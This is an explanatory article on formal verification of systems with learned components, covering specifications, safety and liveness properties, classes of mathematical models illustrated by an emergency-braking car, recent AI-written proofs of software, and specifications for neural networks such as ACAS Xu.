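# Writing safety specifications for AI-enabled systems, and the limits of what can be formally modelled

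## Models, specifications and proofs: the basic terms

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to determine whether a system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find errors and security holes in software. Applying it to a system with a learned component is newer and much harder. A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

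Formal verification starts from three mathematical objects. A model of the system, S, describes how the system can behave. A model of the environment, E, does the same for everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it, including people. A specification, φ (the Greek letter phi), states precisely, in a formal language, which behaviours are acceptable. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure that takes these three and returns yes or no according to whether S, running together with E, satisfies φ. This condition is written S ∥ E ⊨ φ, where ∥ joins the system and environment into a closed loop, in which each acts on the other over time, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

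A verifier that answers "no" usually also returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks φ. Some tools also support a "yes" with a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the property and is easier to check than to find. More recent proposals for provably safe AI use much the same parts, called the world model, specification and verifier, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, has built a programme around this approach.

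### A car that has to brake in time

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle, which a neural network has to detect from camera images. The brakes take hold 0.5 s after detection, and the car then slows at a constant 6 m/s² until it stops. Automatic emergency braking is a standard example in the field, and Seshia (2021) uses it as the central example in the lecture *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. The figures here are round numbers chosen for illustration.

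Let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. Before detection, and for half a second after it, v stays at 20 and d shrinks by 20 metres every second. During braking, v falls by 6 m/s every second and d shrinks at the rate v. The car switches between four modes (cruising, waiting for the brakes, braking and standing), and within each mode its position and speed change smoothly. Engineers call a system that combines discrete switching with continuous physical change a hybrid system.

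The system S consists of the camera, the network, the brake controller and the car. The environment E includes the obstacle, the road surface, the light, the weather, and the people in and around the car. The simplest specification φ is that d, the distance to the obstacle, always stays above zero, though a careful designer would ask for some margin.

These numbers specify the car but not the network. The problem is to work out at what distance, how reliably and in what conditions the network must detect the obstacle for φ to hold, and then to show that the network meets these requirements.

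### What a proof gives that testing does not

If a car stops short of a dummy in a test drive on a dry morning, this shows only that φ held for one starting distance, one obstacle and one angle of the sun. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded half a century ago that tests can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. However, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has only finitely many inputs, trying all of them amounts to a proof.

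Strictly speaking, the camera network falls under the exception, but this doesn't help because there are too many possible images. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, with 256 brightness levels in each of three colour channels, can take 256 to the power 1,800,000 different values, a number with more than four million digits.

A proof replaces trials with reasoning that covers every behaviour of the model. This is why the seL4 project, which maintains an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, claims that verification can establish the absence of bugs.

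A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model's assumptions hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind its proofs: the hardware works as modelled, some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, about 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the machine in a proper initial state, and no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. It adds that even a mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world. For the car, a proof that assumes braking at 6 m/s² does not apply on an icy road where the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s².

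*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence of how much these assumptions matter in practice. The researchers examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications, three were in the verification tools, and the other eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. They searched for bugs in the proved protocols for more than eight months and found none.

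A blog post of April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a similar case involving a file-compression program proved correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. An AI agent tested the program on about 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find a crash in an unverified file parser and a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

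Both samples are small, and the three systems of 2017 were research prototypes. Still, in both samples the proofs held up, and the faults were in what the proofs assumed or left out. This suggests that anyone judging a verified system should spend most of their time on the model and the specification rather than the proof.

### Safety and liveness

Most specifications concern what happens over time, and two kinds of property, safety and liveness, need different treatment. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A run that ends is treated as repeating its last state forever. A system has a property if all its runs belong to the set.

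A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More exactly, P is a safety property if every run that violates it goes irreparably wrong at some identifiable point:

if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of the run σ. "The car never touches the obstacle" fits, since no amount of later braking undoes a collision. A violation therefore always shows in a finite run.

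A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning α has some continuation β for which αβ ∈ P. "The car eventually comes to a stop" is a liveness property because, however long the car has been rolling, it might yet stop. No test of finite length can therefore refute a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns this example into a safety property: "the car stands still within ten seconds of detection" can be refuted by observing the car at the end of the tenth second. Practical requirements often come with deadlines, so safety properties are a broader class than the name suggests.

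Safety properties also cover less than the everyday word "safe". A car that never leaves the garage always satisfies "d stays above zero". Useful requirements tend to combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car keeps braking until it stands still" combines the safety property that the car never releases the brakes while moving with the liveness property that it eventually stops.

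Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of whole seconds of braking left.

### How far to trust a verifier's answer

In practice, a verifier can return "yes", "no" or "unknown". A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

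Many tools for verifying neural networks are sound and incomplete by design. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it can't, because this larger set is easier to compute. If every output in the set is acceptable, the property holds. If some are not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce them, as the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains.

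"Complete" has different meanings in different papers, which can mislead someone comparing tools. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses it as above, to mean that a verifier produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, even though a "true" result does not prove that the property holds. *Sciduction* (2012) uses the reverse definition, in which a complete verifier returns "no" whenever the system violates the specification.

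Soundness is also relative to a model. Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can be sound for a network computed with exact real numbers but unsound for the same network as deployed, because hardware rounds its arithmetic and may perform operations in varying order.

A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. A release note from Lean (2026), dated 28 July, reports a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel, the small core that checks all proofs, accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. A separately written checker did not have this bug, though it had previously had a different one. Independent checkers make such an accidental error much less likely to go unnoticed, but they protect less well against someone trying to fool them all.

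A model is nondeterministic if it lists several possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. In the car example, the model might allow the obstacle to be at any distance and of any colour. Designers usually make such a model of the environment include behaviours that could never occur, so that a proof covering every modelled behaviour also covers the real ones.

An environment model E that allows unrealistic behaviour causes false alarms. If E allows an obstacle to appear one metre ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, no brake controller can satisfy φ, and the verifier returns an uninformative counterexample. Seshia and colleagues expected this problem to make purely nondeterministic models useless for city traffic.

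### Requirements, specifications and reward functions

People usually begin with an informal requirement, such as "the car must not run into things". It is short and everyone agrees with it, but it leaves open whether "things" includes plastic bags, how close the car may come to an object, and whether a collision counts if another driver reverses into the car while it is parked.

A specification has to settle such questions, because it must be either true or false for every run. Seshia writes the one for emergency braking as G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ), which means that the distance between the car and the object exceeds Δ at every moment. The G, meaning "at every moment", is an operator from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. Someone still has to choose Δ and define "dist", and a proof cannot settle whether the result matches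 what people meant by the informal sentence.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system learns by trial and error, and designers normally express its goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or step. Training then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) calls this approach the de facto standard for specifying behaviour in the field.

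A reward function ranks policies but does not mark any run as unacceptable, so it is not a specification in the sense used in formal verification. Suppose it subtracts 1,000 points for a collision and adds 1 for a quicker arrival. A policy that arrives sooner but collides once in 10,000 trips loses a tenth of a point per trip on average and gains a whole one, so it ranks above the careful policy. A larger penalty only changes how rare collisions must be for the faster policy to rank higher. Under a formula that forbids collisions, a run with a collision is a violation no matter how many quick arrivals the policy achieves.

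One also cannot always translate between the two. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies that each can express. It proves, for example, that linear temporal logic and reward machines (reward functions with a small memory attached) can each express tasks that the other cannot.

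According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), Alur and colleagues showed in 2022 that no robust general translation from temporal logic into discounted rewards preserves which policies are best. Researchers later found a translation into long-run average reward. The gap therefore depends partly on the technique used, but a designer who has a reward function should not assume that it encodes a specification.

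### Why learned components upset the procedure

In the classic successes of verification, S was a program or circuit written to do a stated job. For the camera network, the only record of what it should do is a finite set of labelled images that its developers collected. Seshia asks, "How do you specify a car?" Any formula over pixel values that picked out exactly the images containing a car would be as hard to write as the detector itself, and there would be nothing to check it against.

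The formula for the braking system avoids this problem by mentioning only the distance, not the network. Seshia and colleagues recommend this approach of specifying the behaviour of the whole system without fully specifying the learned part. This seems right as a starting point, though it postpones the question of what the network must do.

The second obstacle is the number of possible images, which rules out exhaustive testing and also makes it harder for algorithms to find proofs. The third is the system's environment. A device driver interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface, but a car in rush-hour traffic has no such interface, and it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone how they can change.

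Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry first sorted these troubles into five challenges in July 2016, in a white paper for a workshop on AI safety and control, and much later work has kept their list:

1. Modelling the environment, human beings included, when much about it is uncertain.
2. Writing formal specifications for tasks such as recognising objects.
3. Modelling systems that learn, some of which go on changing after deployment.
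4. Building computational engines that can generate test data and carry out proofs at the necessary scale.
5. Designing systems to be correct by construction, so that verification is not an afterthought.

The 2017 text treats a network with thousands of parameters as a hard case for the third challenge, and networks in use today are many orders of magnitude larger. The first two challenges depend much less on size. Even for a detector with a few thousand parameters, somebody would still have to specify what counts as an obstacle and which roads, weather and drivers the detector will meet.

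## Choosing a class of model for the system

A designer who wants to prove something about the braking car must first choose a class of mathematical model to represent it. The established classes range from a bare list of states to differential equations with random disturbances. A richer class can express more hazards, but proofs in it are harder to find, and for some classes no algorithm can settle every case.

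Researchers compare the classes mainly by reachability, the question of whether a system can ever get from its starting states into a given set of states. For the car, that set contains every state with d ≤ 0. Other safety properties usually reduce to reachability. For example, to check that the brakes never release before the car has stopped, one adds a small automaton that follows the run and enters an error state at the first violation, and tests whether that state is reachable. Reachability is decidable for a class if a single algorithm gives the right answer for every model in it.

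### Finite transition systems

A finite transition system has a finite set of states, a subset of those states where runs may start, and a list of permitted steps from one state to another. It suits digital circuits, communication protocols and anything else that a fixed number of yes/no facts can describe.

A plain search can decide reachability here. It begins with the starting states, follows every permitted step, marks each state it visits and stops when it finds no new states. Its running time is proportional to the number of states and steps.

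The difficulty is the number of states. A system with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ states, so 30 variables give about a billion and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Two 32-bit counters have 2⁶⁴ joint values, and a machine that visited a billion of them per second would need 585 years to visit them all. Reachability, the problem of deciding whether a system can reach a given state, is PSPACE-complete in the length of the system's description, so every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

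Researchers have spent much of the field's history looking for ways around this growth. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) stored a compact formula for a whole set of states instead of listing its members, and handled systems with more than 10²⁰ states. Later tools use a solver for logical formulas to search for a violation within a fixed number of steps, or for an invariant that rules violations out. Engineers now check circuits with thousands of memory bits this way. The number of bits is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because these methods exploit regularity. A tool can fail on a multiplier circuit with a few dozen input bits even if it can check a far larger controller.

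### Ordinary programs

In a program, a state is an assignment of values to variables and the current position in the code. Mathematicians idealise the variables as unbounded integers and the memory as unlimited, which makes reachability undecidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever halt, that is, reach a final state. Marvin Minsky later showed that halting is undecidable even for programs with only two counters and instructions to add one, subtract one and test for zero.

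A real computer has finite memory, so it is strictly a finite transition system. But with one gigabyte of memory it has about 2 to the power of eight billion states, which is too many for its finiteness to be useful.

Program verifiers therefore give up full coverage, precision or automation. Bounded model checkers such as CBMC examine runs only up to a chosen number of loop iterations. Abstract interpreters such as Astrée overestimate the range of values a variable can take, much as many neural-network verifiers overestimate the range of a network's outputs, so they can raise false alarms. In 2003 Astrée proved 132,000 lines of Airbus flight-control code free of run-time errors in under an hour and a half, partly because such code avoids recursion and does not allocate memory as it runs. Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean can handle almost any property, but someone has to supply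 the proof.

### Timed automata

A timed automaton is a finite transition system with clocks that all advance at the same rate as real time. A transition may require a clock's reading to lie between two constants, and it may reset clocks to zero. Timed automata can therefore express deadlines, timeouts and tasks that repeat every ten milliseconds.

Since a clock can show any real number, the system has infinitely many states. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A Theory of Timed Automata*, proved reachability decidable all the same. If two sets of readings agree on the whole-number parts, on which fractional parts are zero and on the order of the others, the automaton can do the same things from both. Readings beyond the largest constant in the model need no further distinction. The infinite space therefore collapses into finitely many regions, at most

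n! · 2ⁿ · (2c₁ + 2) · … · (2cₙ + 2)

for each discrete mode, where n is the number of clocks and cᵢ the largest constant compared with clock i. If every constant is 10, three clocks give a bound of 511,104 regions and six clocks a bound of about 5.2 trillion. The problem is again PSPACE-complete. UPPAAL, the best-known tool, merges regions into larger zones and copes with a few dozen clocks in favourable cases.

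### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton can model quantities that change at rates other than a clock's. It has finitely many modes and several real-valued variables. Each mode has differential equations for the variables and a condition under which the system may stay in that mode. Each jump between modes has a condition that permits it and a rule for resetting variables. The model of the car with four modes is a hybrid automaton.

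Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata. A continuous variable can store a whole number n as 2⁻ⁿ, so halving the variable adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. With two such variables as counters, a hybrid automaton can simulate a Minsky machine, which can run any program. An algorithm that decided reachability for every hybrid automaton would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

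Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, located the boundary quite precisely. They proved reachability decidable, at the same PSPACE cost as for timed automata, under two restrictions:

- Each variable's rate of change lies between constants and does not depend on the other variables. (Such automata are called rectangular.)
- Whenever a jump changes those constants for a variable, it also resets the variable. (Such automata are called initialised.)

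The second restriction stops a variable from carrying an exact value from one kind of motion into another, which is necessary for encoding counters. Adding even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable.

Later work found other ways to make reachability checkable. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) proved in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* that, even without resets, reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, kept nonlinear equations but limited the time and the number of jumps, and accepted a tolerance δ. Their procedure either proves the bad states unreachable or reports that a change of size δ in the model would make them reachable. This tolerance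 seems acceptable in engineering, since a car's safety should not depend on its braking force being exact to one part in a million.

Most tools are not guaranteed to settle every case. SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA overestimate the set of reachable states, so they are sound but incomplete. The 2011 paper that introduced SpaceEx reports results for systems with linear equations and more than 100 variables. With nonlinear equations, about ten variables is a more typical limit. KeYmaera X instead helps a person build a proof from invariants.

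### Models with probabilities

A Markov chain is a finite transition system in which each step has a probability that depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process adds a choice of action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. The choices can represent a controller's decisions, or behaviour of the environment whose probabilities are unknown. Both classes are used to calculate how likely the system is to reach a bad state, rather than whether it can. The calculation can be exact and takes time polynomial in the number of states, but n yes/no variables still produce 2ⁿ states. The main tools are PRISM and Storm.

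A stochastic hybrid system is a hybrid automaton with probabilities added. Jumps may happen at random times, resets may draw random values and noise may disturb the differential equations. Every hybrid automaton is also a stochastic hybrid system, so reachability is undecidable in general. One method cuts the continuous space into a grid, treats each cell as a state of a Markov chain and bounds the resulting error. With 100 cells per variable, three variables need a million cells and six need a trillion. Another method simulates many runs. It scales much better but gives a statistical estimate rather than a proof.

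The table lists the classes roughly by richness, though they can't all be ranked on one scale, since Markov chains add chance to finite systems but have no continuous variables. The sizes are order-of-magnitude figures and depend heavily on the model's structure.

| Class | What it can express | Reachability and its cost | Main tools | Size handled in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite transition system | Order of events, modes, protocols | Decidable; linear in the number of states, PSPACE-complete in the description | SPIN, nuXmv, TLC | Billions of listed states; thousands of memory bits in regular circuits |
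| Ordinary program | Any computation | Undecidable | CBMC, Astrée, Isabelle, Rocq, Lean | Hundreds of thousands of lines for absence of run-time errors; about 10,000 for full correctness by hand |
| Timed automaton | Deadlines, delays, periodic tasks | Decidable; PSPACE-complete | UPPAAL | Up to a few dozen clocks |
| Hybrid automaton | Physical motion with switching control | Undecidable; PSPACE if rectangular and initialised | SpaceEx, Flow*, CORA, KeYmaera X | Over 100 variables if linear; about ten if not |
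| Markov chain, Markov decision process | How likely an event is | Exact probability; polynomial in the number of states | PRISM, Storm | Tens of millions of states, more if regular |
| Stochastic hybrid system | Motion, switching and chance together | Undecidable; approximations with error bounds | StocHy, UPPAAL SMC | A few continuous variables on a grid |

### The braking car in three classes

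The exact answer for the car is easy to work out by hand, so it is a useful check. The car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before it starts to brake and 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking. It therefore stops in time if the network detects the obstacle more than 43.3 m away.

**As a finite transition system.** The model advances time in steps of half a second and records distance in whole metres up to 100. During braking, the speed at the start of each step is 20, 17, 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2 m/s. Together with cruising, waiting and standing, that makes ten situations and about a thousand states, which any model checker can search in an instant. The car covers 9.25, 7.75, 6.25, 4.75, 3.25, 1.75 and 0.33 m in the braking steps, and the model has to round these distances. Rounded up, they total 37 m, and the verifier proves the car safe from 48 m, almost 5 m more than it needs. Rounded down, they total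 30 m, and the verifier reports that the car is safe from 41 m, where the real car would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h. Only rounding up supports a sound proof, although both models look equally reasonable on paper. Both leave out every initial speed except 20 m/s and everything that happens between steps.

In a timed automaton whose time unit is a sixth of a second, the brakes take hold 3 units after detection and the car stops 20 units later. This model is enough to prove that the car stops within 3.84 s of detection. It cannot represent the falling speed, because a clock runs at only one rate. For distance, it can use only the fact that the car never exceeds 20 m/s, and so takes at least D/20 seconds to reach an obstacle D metres away. This proves the car safe only if the obstacle is at least 76.7 m away at detection.

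A **hybrid automaton** models braking with the equations ḋ = −v and v̇ = −6, where the dot means rate of change, and gives the exact stopping distance of 43.3 m. It can also handle ranges of values. If the delay is between 0.4 and 0.6 s and the braking between 5 and 7 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance is 12 + 40 = 52 m.

The equation ḋ = −v takes the model outside the rectangular class because the rate of one variable depends on another. The model becomes rectangular again if the braking is divided into half-second modes and d can shrink in each mode at any rate between that mode's lowest and highest speeds. This raises the required distance to just over 48 m. Because d keeps its value from one mode to the next, the automaton is not initialised, so the 1995 theorem doesn't guarantee an answer. The analysis still terminates because the car passes through each mode only once.

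The hybrid automaton still leaves out how often the network fails to detect an obstacle at 43.3 m, and including that rate requires a model with probabilities.

### How far conventional software has come

The obstacle to verifying ordinary programs used to be the work a proof required. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the seL4 kernel, which had fewer than 10,000 lines of C, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in 2009. The essay's figures for CompCert, a verified C compiler begun in 2005, are roughly 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

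DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested how well systems built with such proofs withstand attack. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012, rebuilt critical software for a small quadcopter and Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, partly on top of seL4. Quanta Magazine reported in 2016 that professional attackers failed to take control of Little Bird in six weeks, despite having more access to its network than a real enemy could expect. This was only a test, but it was a hard one, and the attackers could look for weaknesses that the proofs didn't cover.

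The effort needed for formal verification fell sharply in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, had the language model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to open-source software to try to make it crash. Each test uses a small program to pass the input to the library. Claude turned these existing tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs, which Rocq's small trusted kernel checked.

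EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof for each entry point that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, compiled for RISC-V (an open processor design), with a modelled version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The work took a few weeks.

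The proofs covered inputs that testing had never reached. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists some of the bugs that turned up. One was a counter that could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory during decompression. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired the faulty code and proved the repaired version.

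The specification, "does not crash", is a weak one. That is partly why one method could cover 123 libraries, because nobody had to say what each library is for. A decompressor that silently returned the wrong file would satisfy it, unless the original test compared the result with the right one. The proofs also don't carry over automatically to the same library compiled for a laptop's processor or used by several threads at once. EconoTimes notes that they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic is publishing selected materials and has invited others to check them, but for now much of the evidence comes from the company itself.

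The length of a proof is a poor measure of how much it establishes. The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point, several times the length of the original seL4 proof, but they establish a much weaker property.

Within the next three weeks, two projects removed some of these restrictions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two security firms believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors. Like Anthropic's proof, this one covers the compiled code, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

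Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved more than the absence of crashes. They proved that the compiled library behind the Signal messenger has security properties such as forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote the proof, which is about 6.5 million lines long. Readers still have to trust the specifications and processor model it relies on, which total some 26,000 lines.

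The difficulty now lies in those 26,000 lines. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". It also points out that such a proof would probably not catch code added to the app to copy messages. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, objects in Inc. Russia that a proof gives no protection against failing hardware or user mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its tests still found flaws in the verified code. Wilson sells testing, but his experience fits the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around proved systems in 2017.

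### Verified software around an unverified network

A neural network runs on ordinary software that can be verified like any other, and doing so is worthwhile for AI systems. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes formally verified protocols, among other measures, to keep the most capable state attackers away from a model's weights, the numbers produced by training.

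FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic's researchers built with partners at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, addresses a different threat by producing a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). A customer can detect a provider who has quietly substituted a cheaper model, and an outside evaluator can confirm that the model in service is the one they tested. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally. The team does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and running code agree.

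None of this shows what the network has learned. A proof that the software multiplies and adds correctly holds for every possible set of weights, including random ones, so it applies equally to a good obstacle detector and a useless one. Suppose the car's camera network is given an image of a grey lorry against a grey sky and returns "no obstacle". The car would drive into the lorry even if verified software had computed that output correctly from the weights and a FlashProve certificate confirmed that the right network had produced it.

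When a developer announces a "verified AI system", the first thing to check is whether the theorem depends on the values of the weights. If it holds for any weights, it is about conventional software. It may rule out crashes and tampering, which are real hazards, but the learned behaviour needs its own specification.

### Picking the class

Now that machines write many of the proofs, choosing the model is a larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company does verification commercially, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of abstractions and assumptions.

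A good rule is to choose the simplest class of model that can express the hazard. Writing the hazard as a set of states shows which quantities it involves. If the hazard is that the controller commands braking and acceleration at once, a finite transition system is enough. If the hazard is a brake command that arrives too late, the model needs clocks. A collision involves distance and speed, so it needs a hybrid automaton or a finite model with careful rounding. A limit on how often the detector may miss an obstacle requires probabilities. One car may well need all four models, and four small models are usually easier to check than a single stochastic hybrid system that contains everything.

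Modelling can start before the system exists. Category Labs, which develops software for a blockchain, had only a written design when it began to prove properties of a model of a rule about account balances, and it found the first bug within a few weeks. The team later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, a step that many projects leave out.

Modellers often notice at once that a class is too simple, because they cannot express the hazard in it. A model of the car with only its four modes can be used to prove that braking follows detection, but it cannot represent a collision because it does not include distance. In other cases, the model produces a counterexample that could not happen in reality. If detection occurs at 60 m, the timed automaton above permits a collision at 20 m/s three seconds later, even though the brakes have been on for two and a half seconds by then.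 The remedy is to add only the missing quantity, which here is the falling speed.

If the class of model is too rich, verifiers run for days or return "unknown". A rich class can also require numbers that nobody has. If the designers have to guess the probability that a pedestrian steps into the road, the result looks precise but is no more reliable than the guess. A model that merely allows the pedestrian to step out at any moment would represent what they know more accurately.

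The most dangerous modelling error is one that the verifier cannot detect. If the model fixes the brake delay at 0.5 s but the brakes of a worn car take 0.7 s, the proof still succeeds, even though the real stopping distance is 4 m longer. Engineers can find this error only by comparing the model with the real system, which they do by checking whether the model permits each of a set of recorded drives. If it does not permit even one of them, the proof does not cover the car.

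## Stating what a single neural network must do

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed function f. It takes a list of numbers x, such as sensor readings or pixel values, and returns another list, f(x). A specification for it can therefore be much simpler than one for a whole car, because it need not mention time:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

The specification states that for every input x in a region X, the network's output lies in a region Y of acceptable outputs, which may depend on x. A proof of this statement depends on the values of the weights, so it is a proof about what the network has learned.

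Suppose the braking car has a small second network, f, that takes the distance d and the speed v and returns the deceleration to request from the brakes, in m/s². One requirement might be that f(d, v) ≥ 6 for every d from 0 to 45 m and every v from 19 to 20 m/s. Here X is a rectangle and Y is the set of all decelerations of at least 6 m/s².

### Four common properties

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) surveys the properties that researchers have stated for networks. Most verification work deals with four of these properties or close variants of them. In the table, ‖x − x′‖ means the largest difference between any number in x and its counterpart in x′, and ε and δ are small tolerances that the designer chooses.

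| Property | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | for all x in X: l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | The requested deceleration stays between 0 and 9 m/s² |
| Monotonicity | for all x, x′ in X: if x ⪯ x′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | At the same speed, a nearer obstacle never means weaker braking |
| Local robustness | for all x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε then f gives x the label c | Slight noise in one particular photograph of a lorry never changes the answer "obstacle" |
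| Global robustness | for all x, x′ in X: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | Slight noise in any sensor reading never changes the requested braking by much |

The symbol ⪯ stands for whatever order makes sense for the inputs. In the braking example, x ⪯ x′ means that x and x′ have the same speed and x′ has the shorter distance. In local robustness, x₀ is one given input and c is its correct label.

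Global robustness is too strong a requirement for a network that returns a label. An image that the camera network labels "obstacle" can be changed, one brightness level of one pixel at a time, into an image that it labels "no obstacle". At some step the label flips, even though the images before and after that step are almost identical. Every classifier that gives more than one label therefore violates global robustness. Designers can apply the property to numerical outputs instead, or exclude inputs near the boundary between labels, but most work on image classifiers uses local robustness.

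### A property of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft in feet, the direction θ to it, its heading ψ relative to one's own (both angles in radians), and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft in feet per second. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

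Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated ten properties of these networks. In words, the third says that if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards one's own, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

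They proved it for all 42 networks they tried. The result is narrow, because the region X fills about one forty-millionth of the networks' input space, and two aircraft at the same altitude in that region would meet in less than a second. The proof does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet away.

### From feet to network inputs

Most verifiers read a network in one standard format, ONNX, and a property in another, VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on the network's inputs X_0, X_1 and so on, and on its outputs Y_0, Y_1 and so on. For the ACAS Xu property, the lines for distance and for the five scores look like this:

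```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.303532))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the output lines state the opposite of the requirement, that "clear of conflict" (Y_0) has the lowest score. If the verifier returns "unsat", no input meets all the constraints and the property holds. If it returns "sat", it has found a violation. If the file stated the desired behaviour instead, "sat" would show only that at least one input produces that behaviour.

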